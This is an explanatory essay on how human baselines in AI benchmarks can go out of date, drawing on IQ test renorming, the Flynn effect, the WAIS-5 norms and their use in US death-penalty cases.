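# Shifting human baselines in AI evaluation and what the renorming of IQ tests teaches

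## What does it mean to say that an AI performs at human level?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system performs at human level when it does about as well as people on some set of tasks. Researchers usually test this with a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. They compare the AI's result with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks, under stated conditions and at a stated date. Intelligence testing has relied on comparison groups for far longer. Testers learned that these groups go out of date, so they renorm the tests, which means testing a new group and resetting the scores to it. Human baselines for AI can also go out of date, and the experience of IQ testing helps to show how.

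An AI performs at human level when it does a task as well as people do, whatever method it uses. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like ones, which also share people's uncertainties and typical mistakes. A program that solves mathematics problems by methods no person would use can be human-level without being human-like.

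### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores

A raw score is the plain count or share of tasks that a test-taker gets right. Someone who answers 34 of 50 items correctly has a raw score of 34, and nobody can judge from that number alone whether 34 is good. Test publishers therefore give the test to a norm sample, the group of people whose scores define what counts as average. They can then report a percentile, which is the percentage of the norm sample that scored lower, or a standard score, which gives the distance from the average in units of the sample's spread:

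z = (X − mean) / SD

X is the raw score. The mean and the standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean) come from the norm sample. IQ tests put z on a more familiar scale:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose the norm sample averaged 28 with an SD of 6. A raw score of 34 then gives z = 1 and an IQ of 115, which is about the 84th percentile if scores are normally distributed. If the norm sample had averaged 31 with the same SD, the same 34 correct answers would give z = 0.5, an IQ of 107.5 and roughly the 69th percentile.

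Percentiles, z-scores and IQs are norm-referenced scores because they place someone relative to a norm sample. A criterion-referenced score records whether someone met a fixed standard, regardless of how others do. A driving examiner, for example, passes everyone who drives safely, whether that is a tenth of the candidates or nearly all of them. The claim that an AI passed the US licensing exam for certified public accountants (CPAs) is criterion-referenced, whereas the claim that it outperforms accountants is norm-referenced and can become false if accountants improve.

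*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies the norm-referenced method directly to AI. Its subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It proposes testing each system in ten areas, such as memory and reasoning, and giving people the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The result is the percentage of people the system outperforms. The norm sample would be a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so a system above the median in all ten areas would match at least half of that group. The paper doesn't require a system to match the best person in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

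Comparing an AI with the median adult gives "human level" a definite meaning, but a hospital or an accounting firm may have little use for that comparison, because the median adult cannot diagnose a rare disease or close a company's books.

### The parts of a human baseline

To interpret a human baseline, a reader needs to know who took part, which tasks they did, how much time and pay they got, what tools they had, and when they did the work. Two evaluators who make different choices about these things can reach opposite conclusions about the same AI.

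Medical diagnosis shows how much tools matter. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early study of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, tested 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked through difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* by asking questions and ordering tests through the same interface as the AI. They could not use language models or search engines, partly because the original cases are online. The physicians averaged 19.9% correct, and the best reached 41%.

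Later results include doctors with and without reference material. *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"; 박, 2026), a report for the Korean news site iNews24, says that general practitioners without references diagnosed 22% of cases correctly, while doctors with textbooks and internet search diagnosed 36%. An AI that scored 30% on these cases would beat the first group and lose to the second. MAI-DxO scored 83%, so the rule on references affects only the size of its lead. Its lead was smaller on emergency-department cases, where it scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

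The choice of people to compare the AI with is harder to settle. All 21 physicians in the 2025 study were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. 박 reports an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would handle such cases in a real hospital, and *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* raises the question of whether to compare AI with individual physicians or with whole teams. The results support the claim that MAI-DxO outperforms a lone generalist on rare, hard cases, but they don't show how it would compare with the people who normally diagnose such cases.

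Too little time or motivation can also lower a baseline. The physicians in the 2025 study had no time limit, yet they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on a case. The researchers had asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to rush.

Evaluators must then choose a number to represent the group. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, describes tests of 458 members of the public on 135 puzzle-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. Participants came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions, received about $130 plus $5 for each environment they solved, and had one attempt at each. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people beat each environment. In the data it released for 25 environments, people succeeded in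 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Both figures are correct, but 100% is not the score of a typical person.

The same confusion affects comparisons between editions. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a commentary on the benchmark's predecessor, explains that the human "100%" for ARC-AGI-2 likewise means that two or more people solved at least part of each task. The 98% for ARC-AGI-1 measures something different, so the two figures do not show that people found the tests equally easy.

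Some evaluators use the best performer instead. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill at choosing and designing experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its expert baseline. Recruiting more experts per task tends to raise this kind of baseline, which makes the AI look worse even if the experts are no more skilled. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two people scores on average 0.56 SD above the mean, and the best of ten scores 1.54 SD above it.

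The AI's test conditions need the same attention. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between steps. In another setup, the model could also write and run code. ARC Prize warns that this setup no longer matches the conditions of its human testing, in which people had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

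### What evaluators should report

Many published baselines leave such details out. In *Position*, a paper calling for more rigour and transparency in human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. They applied it to 115 human baselines in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI robustly, although claims of "super-human" performance are common.

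Several of their points reappear in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Citing Wei and colleagues among others, *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that small samples are common and give noisy estimates. Evaluators should ideally set the number of participants with a power calculation, which calculates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Recruitment can bias the sample. Evaluators sometimes save money by giving people a shortened test, which may make the results less comparable with the AI's. People also need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard. If they are poorly motivated, the baseline will be artificially low, which in this field makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

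The standard has two levels, a minimum and full credit. To meet the minimum, a developer must state how many people took part, their qualifications, their scores, how much time they had and what resources they could use. Full credit also requires the recruitment method, a measure of uncertainty, any important differences between the human test and the AI's, the incentives, and the time people actually spent. The developer must include this information in its own report on the model even if someone else ran the baseline, which makes it harder to reuse an old figure without its context.

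None of this obliges anyone to give the date of testing. McCaslin and colleagues recommend comparing AI with humans partly because human performance is more static than the latest AI results. That is fair over a few months, but IQ testing gives reason to doubt it over decades. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting template, includes a question about which humans took part, under which conditions, and how the evaluators ensured comparability, but an evaluator could answer it carefully without giving the year.

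### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a comparison whose conditions are mostly on record. Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks with the help of working professionals, hired 12 licensed accountants (CPAs) with about five and a half years' experience on average. It gave them four simplified tasks from APEX-Accounting, its benchmark of month-end bookkeeping. Each task required searching a company's working files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results. The accountants worked without AI, so this is an unaided baseline. Mercor had designed the study to measure how much AI would help them, but the models alone scored perfectly, which left no room for improvement.

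The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Using the US median wage for accountants, Barton estimates the human cost at $10.35 for each grading criterion met, compared with $0.21 for the model.

The gap is too wide for sampling error to explain, even with only twelve people. If their scores were spread as widely as an average of 37% permits, the top of a 95% confidence interval (a range built to capture the true average in 95% of repeated studies) would be near 69%. But the sample is too small to show that no such accountant could match the model. If one in five could score 100%, a random sample of twelve would miss all of them about 7% of the time.

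The task writers had expected only 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. The accountants Mercor tested scored 37%, slightly above the forecast for juniors, which is no sign that they were unusually weak. But the verdict on a model might change if different people were tested. A model that scored 45% would beat the accountants Mercor tested but fall short of the forecast for mid-level accountants.

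The task authors first designed the tasks to make AI models fail, and the tasks came to include realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that built on one another, so a single overlooked number could ruin a score. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. One task author concluded that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". Barton accepts that the study tested what AI does best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out work with clients. On this account, the study does not show that accountants are replaceable.

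Results on the full benchmark support that caution. *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Mercor, 2026) reports a top score of 71.5% of the grading criteria, and the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. Mercor concludes that AI agents "cannot yet reliably close the books". The benchmark also covers only part of the profession, since it excludes tax, audit and multi-currency accounting. These results don't contradict the 100%. Claude Opus 5 beat a group of accountants on simplified tasks, which is a norm-referenced result, while closing the books reliably is a criterion that a system can fail to meet however poorly people do.

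The same model performs worse than people on different tasks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, where 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the median person who completed it. That was the highest score of any model at the time. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

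### Nine people and a three-point lead

Sampling error matters much more when the scores are close. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, a description by a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 213 questions with six answer options each and labels the baseline provisional. Each person answered 25 randomly chosen questions, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a browser company. That makes 225 answers in all, and the standard error of the average is at least:

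√(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.025

The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side, so the average for people like these could easily be 79% or 88%. Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula treats the 225 answers as independent. Only nine people gave those answers, and someone who falls for one trick question will probably fall for others. If the nine personal averages had a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval would be about 7.7 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would take roughly 100 people.

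Tabbit lists scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, 83.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 81.9% for the older Claude Fable 5, all collected on 8 September 2026. All three fall inside the narrower interval, so the baseline cannot show which of them is above or below human level. SimpleBench's website now crosses out an earlier statement that people outperformed every tested model. Neither people's 1.8-point lead over Claude Fable 5 nor Claude Fable 5.1's later 2.9-point lead over people was strong evidence of a real difference.

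### Four things that can drift

Testing more participants would give a more precise human baseline for the day of the test, but people's skills, the tools they use, the test, and the judges can all change afterward.

Skills may already be changing in some professions. Bloomberg Government's *CFA, CPA Exams Prove Valuable Skills* reports that candidates for the CPA licence and the chartered financial analyst (CFA) qualification did worse on their exams over the same years that language models went from failing such exams to passing them. The results stayed within historical norms, so the fall may be ordinary variation. Outscoring the average candidate would still have been slightly easier for a model at the end of the period than at the start.

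Tools change even when a study's rules stay the same. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* barred search engines partly because some now display AI-generated summaries. A doctor who is allowed to search the internet may therefore get help from AI, which moves the result from an unaided baseline towards an AI-assisted one, where people are allowed to use named AI tools.

A test's owners can revise its scoring as well as its tasks. ARC Prize first measured efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 against the second-best human player on each level, then switched to the median player because one lucky run could set the baseline too high. This switch and a change to the maximum score per level together raised results by only about half a percentage point, but they also changed what a score of 100% meant.

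Judges decide which answers count as correct, and other people may disagree with them. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning, and participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about recognising supportive language, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. An AI that learned to reproduce the official answers would appear far above human level on that task, but a new panel of judges could remove most of its lead by changing the answer key.

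## How do IQ tests keep their norms up to date, and what happens when they do not?

IQ test publishers renorm each test every 10 to 15 years. If they wait much longer, the test compares people today with an earlier population. Scores based on outdated norms can affect which children receive special education and, in the United States, which prisoners the state may execute.

### How a publisher renorms a test

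The Wechsler scales have been the world's most popular IQ tests for more than half a century. The fifth edition of the adult version, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), came out in August 2024. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes how the publisher collected the new norms. Between February 2023 and January 2024, the publisher tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each older band. It chose them to closely match 2022 US census data on sex, ethnic group, education level and region. A sample with too many graduates would set the average too high, and people who took the test later would get IQ scores that were too low.

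The publisher then has to put the raw scores on a common scale. A point on a vocabulary test and a point on a timed coding task don't represent the same amount of ability, so it can't simply add them up. It converts each raw score into a scaled score, which has a mean of 10 and an SD of 3 among people of the same age. Full-scale IQ on the WAIS-5 combines seven of these subtests, including Vocabulary, Block Design and Coding, so an average person's scaled scores add up to 70. If the subtests have an average correlation of 0.5 with one another, the SD of that sum is:

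3 × √(7 + 7 × 6 × 0.5) ≈ 15.9

A sum of 86 is then about one SD above the mean and becomes an IQ of 115. Someone who is one SD above average on every subtest has a sum of 91 and an IQ of about 120 rather than 115, because few people score that high on all seven.

Separate norms for each age band cause two problems. A band of 180 people gives a noisy average, with a standard error of about 1.1 IQ points (15/√180). People also change comparison groups overnight when they move into the next band, so the same answers can earn a different IQ the day after a birthday. Many publishers now use continuous norming, which fits smooth curves to the way the mean and spread of raw scores change with age:

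z = (X − μ(a)) / σ(a)

Here μ(a) and σ(a) are the mean and SD that the curves give for someone of exact age a. The norms for each age group also use data from neighbouring groups, which reduces the noise and removes the jumps. But if the curve has the wrong shape, the norms will be wrong for a range of ages.

Publishers usually change the questions when they update the norms, so the new norms alone don't show how far the standard has moved. To measure the shift, they give the old and new editions to the same people. For the WAIS-5, 186 people aged 16 to 90 took both it and the WAIS-IV, on average four weeks apart. People tend to do better the second time they take such a test, so the publisher balanced the order, with some taking the old edition first and others the new one.

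Suppose people score d points higher on the old edition because its norms are out of date, and p points higher on whichever test they take second because of practice. The old score minus the new score is d − p for those who took the old edition first and d + p for those who took the new one first. The average of the two is d, so the practice effect cancels out. If d were 1.9 and p were 4, the two groups would show differences of −2.1 and +5.9. If everyone had taken the old edition first, the old norms would have wrongly appeared too strict. The publisher reports the results in the test's technical manual so that psychologists can see how scores on the two editions compare.

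### How old norms may be

Publishers used to wait much longer. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), first published in 1949, went about 25 years without a revision, and so did the first WAIS. According to Winter and colleagues, psychologists began to press for faster renorming in the 1990s, once they knew how quickly norms went out of date. A 2002 Supreme Court decision that made IQ important in death-penalty cases added to the pressure. The WAIS-IV still went 16 years before it was replaced, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

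Some test-review bodies set age limits for norms. COTAN, the Dutch committee that reviews psychological tests, marks norms as outdated after 15 years and as unusable after 20. The review model of the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) rates norms less than 10 years old as excellent and norms 20 or more years old as inadequate. These limits are a useful warning, but they apply to every kind of test, including those on which performance has hardly changed.

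### How Flynn found the rise

Renorming hides long-term changes in performance because each revision resets the average IQ to 100. If everyone answers more questions correctly than their parents did, the publisher raises the number of correct answers needed for a score of 100.

James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, found the trend by comparing the scores of people who had taken two tests with norms from different years. In *The Mean IQ of Americans* (1984) he combined 73 studies of about 7,500 people, who generally scored higher on the test with the older norms. If a group averages 108 on an old test and 100 on a new one, the people who set the old norms must have performed about 8 points worse than the people who set the new ones. Flynn linked successive editions of the Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests this way and estimated that Americans had gained 13.8 points between 1932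 and 1978, or 0.3 points a year. The rise became known as the Flynn effect.

The method requires the two tests to measure much the same thing, since a group could also score higher on one test because its questions suit them better. Even then, a higher score doesn't prove that people have become more intelligent. Determining whether they have requires evidence about the individual test items.

### Why estimates of the rise differ

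*The Flynn Effect* (Trahan, Stuebing and colleagues, 2014) combined 285 studies in which a total of 14,031 people had taken two tests with norms from different years. Scores rose by an average of 2.3 points a decade (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.6). The average was 2.9 for modern Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests alone, close to Flynn's figure. So the choice of tests explains part of the disagreement between estimates of two and three points. The order in which people took the tests and how researchers recruited them also affected the estimates.

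Pietschnig and Voracek's *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (2015) covers a wider range of evidence, with data from almost 4 million people in 31 countries between 1909 and 2013. It estimates that full-scale IQ rose by an average of 0.28 points a year. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on tests of fluid intelligence, which involve solving unfamiliar problems, but by only 0.21 on tests of crystallized intelligence, which draw on acquired knowledge such as vocabulary. At these rates, after 20 years fluid norms would be out by about 8 points and crystallized norms by about 4.

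The two meta-analyses disagree about whether the rise has slowed. Pietschnig and Voracek found smaller gains in recent decades, while Trahan and colleagues found no sign of a decline on the modern tests they examined. Both used data from before the WAIS-5.

### What the WAIS-5 showed

The 186 people who took both the WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5, the two latest editions of the adult test, averaged 101.6 on the older edition and 99.7 on the newer one. After about 16 years, the older norms therefore inflated scores by 1.9 points, which implies that performance rose by 1.2 points a decade. Had it risen by three points a decade, the gap would have been 4.8 points. A similar comparison of the WAIS-III and WAIS-IV showed a rise of 2.6 points a decade.

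Winter and colleagues list the small sample among the study's limitations, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Scores on the two editions had a correlation of 0.92. With an SD of 15 on each test, the gap between one person's two scores would have an SD of about 6 points, and the average gap for 186 people would have a standard error of 0.44. The two norm samples, each of about 2,000 people, add roughly 0.33 each:

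√(0.44² + 0.33² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.64

That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.2 points over the 16 years, or 0.4 to 2 points a decade. This rough calculation treats the norm samples as random draws from the population, but a rise of three points a decade is still well outside the range.

A second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The publisher also gave 98 people aged 16 both the WAIS-5 and the fifth edition of the children's test, the WISC-V, which had norms from 2013. The gap was 1.2 points over ten years, the same rate as the first comparison gave. Winter and colleagues treat this agreement as a degree of cross-validation. But with 98 people and a correlation of 0.87, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 2.7 points, even before allowing for error in the norms. A result of zero or two points would have been almost as likely, so the exact match is partly luck. The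 comparison also provides no evidence about children under 16.

Balancing the order removes practice effects only if people gain as much from practice on one edition as on the other, and they may not. When people under 70 took the same edition twice, they gained 4.4 to 5 points on the WAIS-IV but only 3.7 on the WAIS-5. If the gains differed by a similar amount when people switched editions, the study would have overstated the gap by about 0.4 points. Correcting for this would make the rise even smaller, roughly one point a decade.

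A more serious objection is that the test changed. A peer reviewer, whose comments the journal published alongside the paper by Winter and colleagues, pointed out that full-scale IQ used ten subtests on the WAIS-IV and seven on the WAIS-5. The share of subtests measuring working memory and processing speed fell from 40% to about 29%. Scores for different abilities have risen at different rates, so a new mix of subtests might produce a different result. The researchers first replied with a comparison of subtests. After the reviewer found it unconvincing, they removed it and acknowledged that the changes might explain part of the apparent slowdown.

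This objection probably can't explain most of it. Today's average person scores 100 on a new edition's norms, whichever subtests it contains. That person's score on the old edition depends on the old subtests and norms. The new mix of subtests therefore doesn't affect the gap for a group that mirrors the population. It could matter for the 186 people in the study, 65% of whom were women, if they were unusually good or bad at the abilities that lost weight. Performance on the WAIS-IV's particular subtests may also have risen more slowly than performance on those of earlier editions.

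The study compares only two dates, so it can't show what happened between them. Scores might have risen slowly throughout. Or they might have kept rising at 0.3 points a year until 2019, gaining about 3.6 points, and then fallen by 1.7 during and after the pandemic. Someone who took the WAIS-IV in 2019 would need a different score correction in each case.

### How renorming changed diagnoses

Psychologists generally diagnose an intellectual disability only if a person has an IQ of about 70 or below, two standard deviations under the average, and also has difficulty with everyday skills. A few points therefore matter most for people near the threshold. If IQs follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of the population scores below 70 on current norms. If outdated norms inflate scores by 5 points, only people who would score below 65 on current norms score below 70, which is about 1% of the population.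 Switching to a new edition with current norms then more than doubles the share below 70 without any change in people's ability.

Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci (2003), in *The Flynn Effect and U.S. Policies*, found this effect in school records from nine sites across the United States. Students with scores in the borderline or mild intellectual disability range lost 5.6 points on average when they switched to a renormed test, and they were more likely to be diagnosed with intellectual disability than similar students who retook the same edition. Flynn's rate of 0.3 points a year predicts a similar drop of 5.1 points over the 17 years between the norms of the revised WISC (1972) and those of the next edition (1989).

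*Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* reports a similar pattern in another group of special-education students. Children who moved to newer norms dropped substantially in IQ, while those who took the revised WISC repeatedly gained very slightly. Across all the children, scores did not differ significantly between the first and second tests, so the average hid the effect of changing norms. The study concludes that a failure of special-education services is unlikely to explain the drop, but a school that didn't know about the new norms could easily have blamed its teaching.

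Outdated norms can also deny people help. Winter and colleagues note that inflated scores on old adult tests may change a school-leaver's classification from intellectual disability to learning disability, which can affect their access to social security and disability support. Federal law requires schools to re-evaluate students in special education at least every three years, which is one reason Winter and colleagues consider correcting scores less important in schools. But retesting doesn't solve the problem if each test uses the same old norms. It only ensures that students take the new edition soon after the school buys it, and they may gain or lose a diagnosis as a result.

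### The dispute over death-penalty cases

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that executing people with an intellectual disability violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. It left the states to decide who qualifies. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause’s Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) describes the clinical criteria the Court referred to: significantly below-average intellectual functioning, significant limitations in everyday skills, and onset before age 18. Alabama and several other states define the first criterion as an IQ of 70 or below.

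Flynn argued in *Tethering the Elephant* (2006) that courts should subtract 0.3 points from a defendant's IQ score for every year between the norming of the test and the day the defendant took it. The legal standard compares a person with the general population of the time. Without a correction, two defendants who would give identical answers could receive different scores because one took a newer edition of the test, and only one of the defendants might be eligible for execution. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), whose definitions courts often consult, also recommends this correction. The standard American psychiatric manual includes an instruction for clinicians to take the Flynn effect into account.

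The correction adjusts a defendant's score for a change in the comparison group. Opponents sometimes object that a population average can't show what happened to one individual, but this misunderstands the correction, which doesn't depend on any change in the defendant's own ability.

A better objection is that nobody knows exactly how fast scores change among the people whose cases are in dispute. Winter and colleagues cite a study by Platt and colleagues (2019) that tested abstract reasoning in more than 10,000 American adolescents. Scores rose by 3.5 points a decade among those with IQs over 130 but fell by 4.9 points a decade among those under 70. If the same were true of adult defendants, courts would need to add points to low scores. But when 49 adults with low IQs took both the WAIS-III and WAIS-IV, they averaged 68.6 on the older test and 65.5 on the newer one, which implies a rise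 of 2.8 points a decade, almost the usual rate. The second study is more useful to a court because it used a full IQ test and adults of the relevant ability, but it had very few participants.

The rate used to correct for old norms can decide a legal case. Winter and colleagues describe a death-row prisoner, under the pseudonym Jerome D., who had a new sentencing hearing in 2024. His state allowed a diagnosis of intellectual disability only if his corrected IQ was 75 or below. He scored 80 on the WAIS-IV, which then had norms 16.5 years old. A correction of 0.3 points a year lowered his score by 5 points to 75, and he met the other criteria, so he qualified. At the WAIS-5 rate of 0.12 points a year, his score would have been 78 and he would not have qualified. Even the average rate of 0.23 from Trahan and colleagues would have left him at 76.2, just above the cutoff.

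Jerome's corrected scores on four earlier IQ tests were all above 76. He met the limit only on the test with the oldest norms, where the result depended most on the assumed rate. By the end of 2024, a psychologist could have given him the WAIS-5 and compared him directly with a sample from 2023.

Repeated testing can also inflate scores. Another prisoner, Justin C., scored 74 on the nonverbal part of the revised WISC at the age of ten and a half, and 86 on the same part nine months later. Winter and colleagues attribute the increase to practice. The AAIDD tells examiners to consider practice effects, but neither it nor the psychiatric manual specifies how many points to subtract. A defendant who has been tested many times may therefore have scores inflated by both outdated norms and practice, and only the effect of outdated norms has a standard correction.

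### The current legal position

Winter and colleagues write that state and federal courts have typically applied the Flynn correction since 2002, but the case law is less consistent than that. In *Ex parte Cathey* (2014), the highest criminal court in Texas allowed judges to consider the age of a test's norms but not to subtract a set number of points. In *Ledford v. Warden* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia held that trial judges don't have to apply the correction.

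The Supreme Court has ruled on random measurement error but not on ageing norms. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), it struck down Florida's rule that anyone who scored above 70 was eligible for execution. It held that courts must treat a score as a range based on the test's standard error of measurement, or how much one person's results would vary by chance. In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), it applied this to a man who scored 74. His range was 69 to 79, so the Texas court had to consider evidence about his everyday functioning.

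The Supreme Court took up *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) to decide how courts should consider several IQ scores together. Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama jury had convicted of murder, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All five scores were above 70, but the error range for the lowest extended down to 69. A federal trial court considered the scores alongside expert testimony and evidence of his everyday functioning, called it a "close case", and found that he had an intellectual disability. The appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court heard arguments in December 2025 and dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 without answering the question, so the ruling that Alabama cannot execute Smith stands.

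Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, supported the dismissal. She noted that all sides agreed there was no single correct way to combine the scores, and that no expert at the trial had used any of the formulas Alabama now proposed. Justice Alito dissented, joined in full by two other justices and in part by Chief Justice Roberts. He called it "flagrantly unsound" to rely on the bottom of the range for a person's lowest score. He would have allowed courts to use a composite score, the median, or an expert's judgment about where the scores cluster. Justice Thomas argued that the Court should overrule *Atkins*.

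None of the methods in Alito's opinion for the Supreme Court dissenters would correct for outdated norms. Random errors tend to cancel out when a person takes several tests, but old norms push every score upwards. If all five of a defendant's scores are 4 points too high, the median is also 4 points too high. A composite score would be worse in one respect, because its narrower range would suggest more certainty about the wrong number. Outdated norms and practice can both make an IQ score overestimate someone's intelligence, although the dissent cites a psychiatric guide for the claim that there is "no reason why" a score would do so.

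The dismissal leaves state and lower federal courts free to accept the correction, reject it or treat the age of the norms as one piece of evidence among others. Winter and colleagues urge them to take the WAIS-5 results into account, but acknowledge that a smaller correction would make more people eligible for execution. One peer reviewer asked why courts should act on such limited evidence, so the researchers toned down the paper. The other predicted that lawyers would introduce the paper in many capital cases.

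### Correcting old scores and measuring again

Suppose a defendant scores 72 on a test with norms that are 20 years old. The corrected score depends on how much people's performance has risen since the publisher collected those norms:

| Assumed rise | Points a year | Points subtracted | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIDD rule | 0.30 | 6.0 | 66.0 |
| Average in Trahan and colleagues | 0.23 | 4.6 | 67.4 |
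| WAIS-5 comparison | 0.12 | 2.4 | 69.6 |
| No rise | 0 | 0 | 72.0 |

The first three rates put the defendant below a limit of 70, and the last puts him above it. If scores rose at 0.3 points a year for the first ten years and then stopped, the corrected score would be 69. The right correction depends on how much scores rose during those particular 20 years, and a long-term average is only a guess at that.

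The WAIS-5 results therefore discredit only some corrections. If the defendant took the test in 1995 on norms from the 1970s, evidence of a slowdown after 2008 is irrelevant, and estimates of about three points a decade come from the right period. For a WAIS-IV score from 2023, the WAIS-5 comparison is the best evidence available, and it supports subtracting about 2 points rather than the almost 5 that the AAIDD rule would subtract.

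A correction is most reliable when researchers have measured performance both before and after the test date, because they can then estimate the level in between. Until a new edition appears, they have to assume that the earlier trend has continued. Users of the WAIS-IV relied on this assumption for 16 years, and it turned out to be wrong by about 3 points. The error grew every year, so the correction was least reliable for the oldest norms, where it was also largest.

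Measuring again takes more work than applying a formula. The publisher could measure the shift so precisely from the 186 people who took both editions only because it had also tested 2,020 others to establish the new average. If it had given those 186 people the old test alone, their average of 101.6 might have meant that the population had improved by 1.6 points, or that the group was slightly more able than average. A small retest can show that something has changed, but measuring the size of the change requires a sample chosen in the same way as the original one.

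Evaluators who reuse an old human baseline for AI usually have even less evidence than the courts of how scores change over time. Estimating a rate of change requires at least two comparable measurements, and Mercor's study of 12 accountants provides only one, an average score of 37% without AI. One measurement can't show whether similar accountants would score higher or lower five years later. To compare a future model with the accountants of that time, an evaluator would have to test accountants again, because there is no known yearly rate for adjusting the 37%.

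## When scores rise or fall, have people changed or has the test?

Suppose Mercor tests accountants again in five years and their average has fallen from 37% to 30%. The accountants may have become worse at bookkeeping, or the tasks may have aged, for example by using a file layout that younger accountants rarely see. We can't tell which from the average alone. Psychologists compare results on individual questions and subtests to check whether a test has measurement invariance, meaning that it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in two groups or periods.

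### What goes into a change in the average

A simple model of a test score is:

x = τ + λθ + ε

Here x is a person's score on one question or subtest, and θ is the person's ability, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ is how many points each extra unit of ability adds. The intercept τ is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, so an easy question has a high τ. The error ε covers luck and lapses, and averages to zero across many people.

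If λ stays the same between two years, the average score changes by:

change in average x = λ × (change in average θ) + change in τ

We can't tell from a single question which term is responsible, but comparing several can help, because a change in ability affects each one in proportion to its loading. If ability falls by 0.2 SD, a subtest with a loading of 0.8 should fall by 0.16 and one with a loading of 0.5 should fall by 0.10. If the first falls by 0.16 but the second falls by 0.40, the extra 0.30 comes from a lower τ.

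Researchers usually check invariance in steps. They test whether the same subtests group together in both periods, then whether the loadings, the intercepts, and finally the amount of random error are equal. Comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well as equal loadings, because a subtest can become harder for everyone while its loading stays the same.

The method cannot distinguish a fall in ability from a change that makes every question harder in proportion to its loading. To detect drift, researchers therefore have to assume that at least some questions have stayed the same.

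### How two old questions can produce a decline

A hypothetical general knowledge test has ten questions. In 2000, 70% of people answered each one correctly, so the average score was 7. Each standard deviation of ability raises a person's chance of answering a question correctly by 15 percentage points.

By 2020 ability has fallen by one IQ point, or 1/15 of an SD, which lowers the success rate on each question by one percentage point. Two of the questions, about telegrams and carbon paper, have also become unfamiliar, and only 40% of people now answer them correctly. The new average is:

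8 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.40 = 6.32

The average score has fallen by 0.68. A researcher who assumes that the test works as it did in 2000 will divide this by the combined loading of the ten questions, 1.5, and report a fall of 0.45 SD, or 6.8 IQ points. The true fall is one IQ point. Two questions that have aged account for 85% of the apparent decline, and a researcher who drops them will get the right answer from the other eight.

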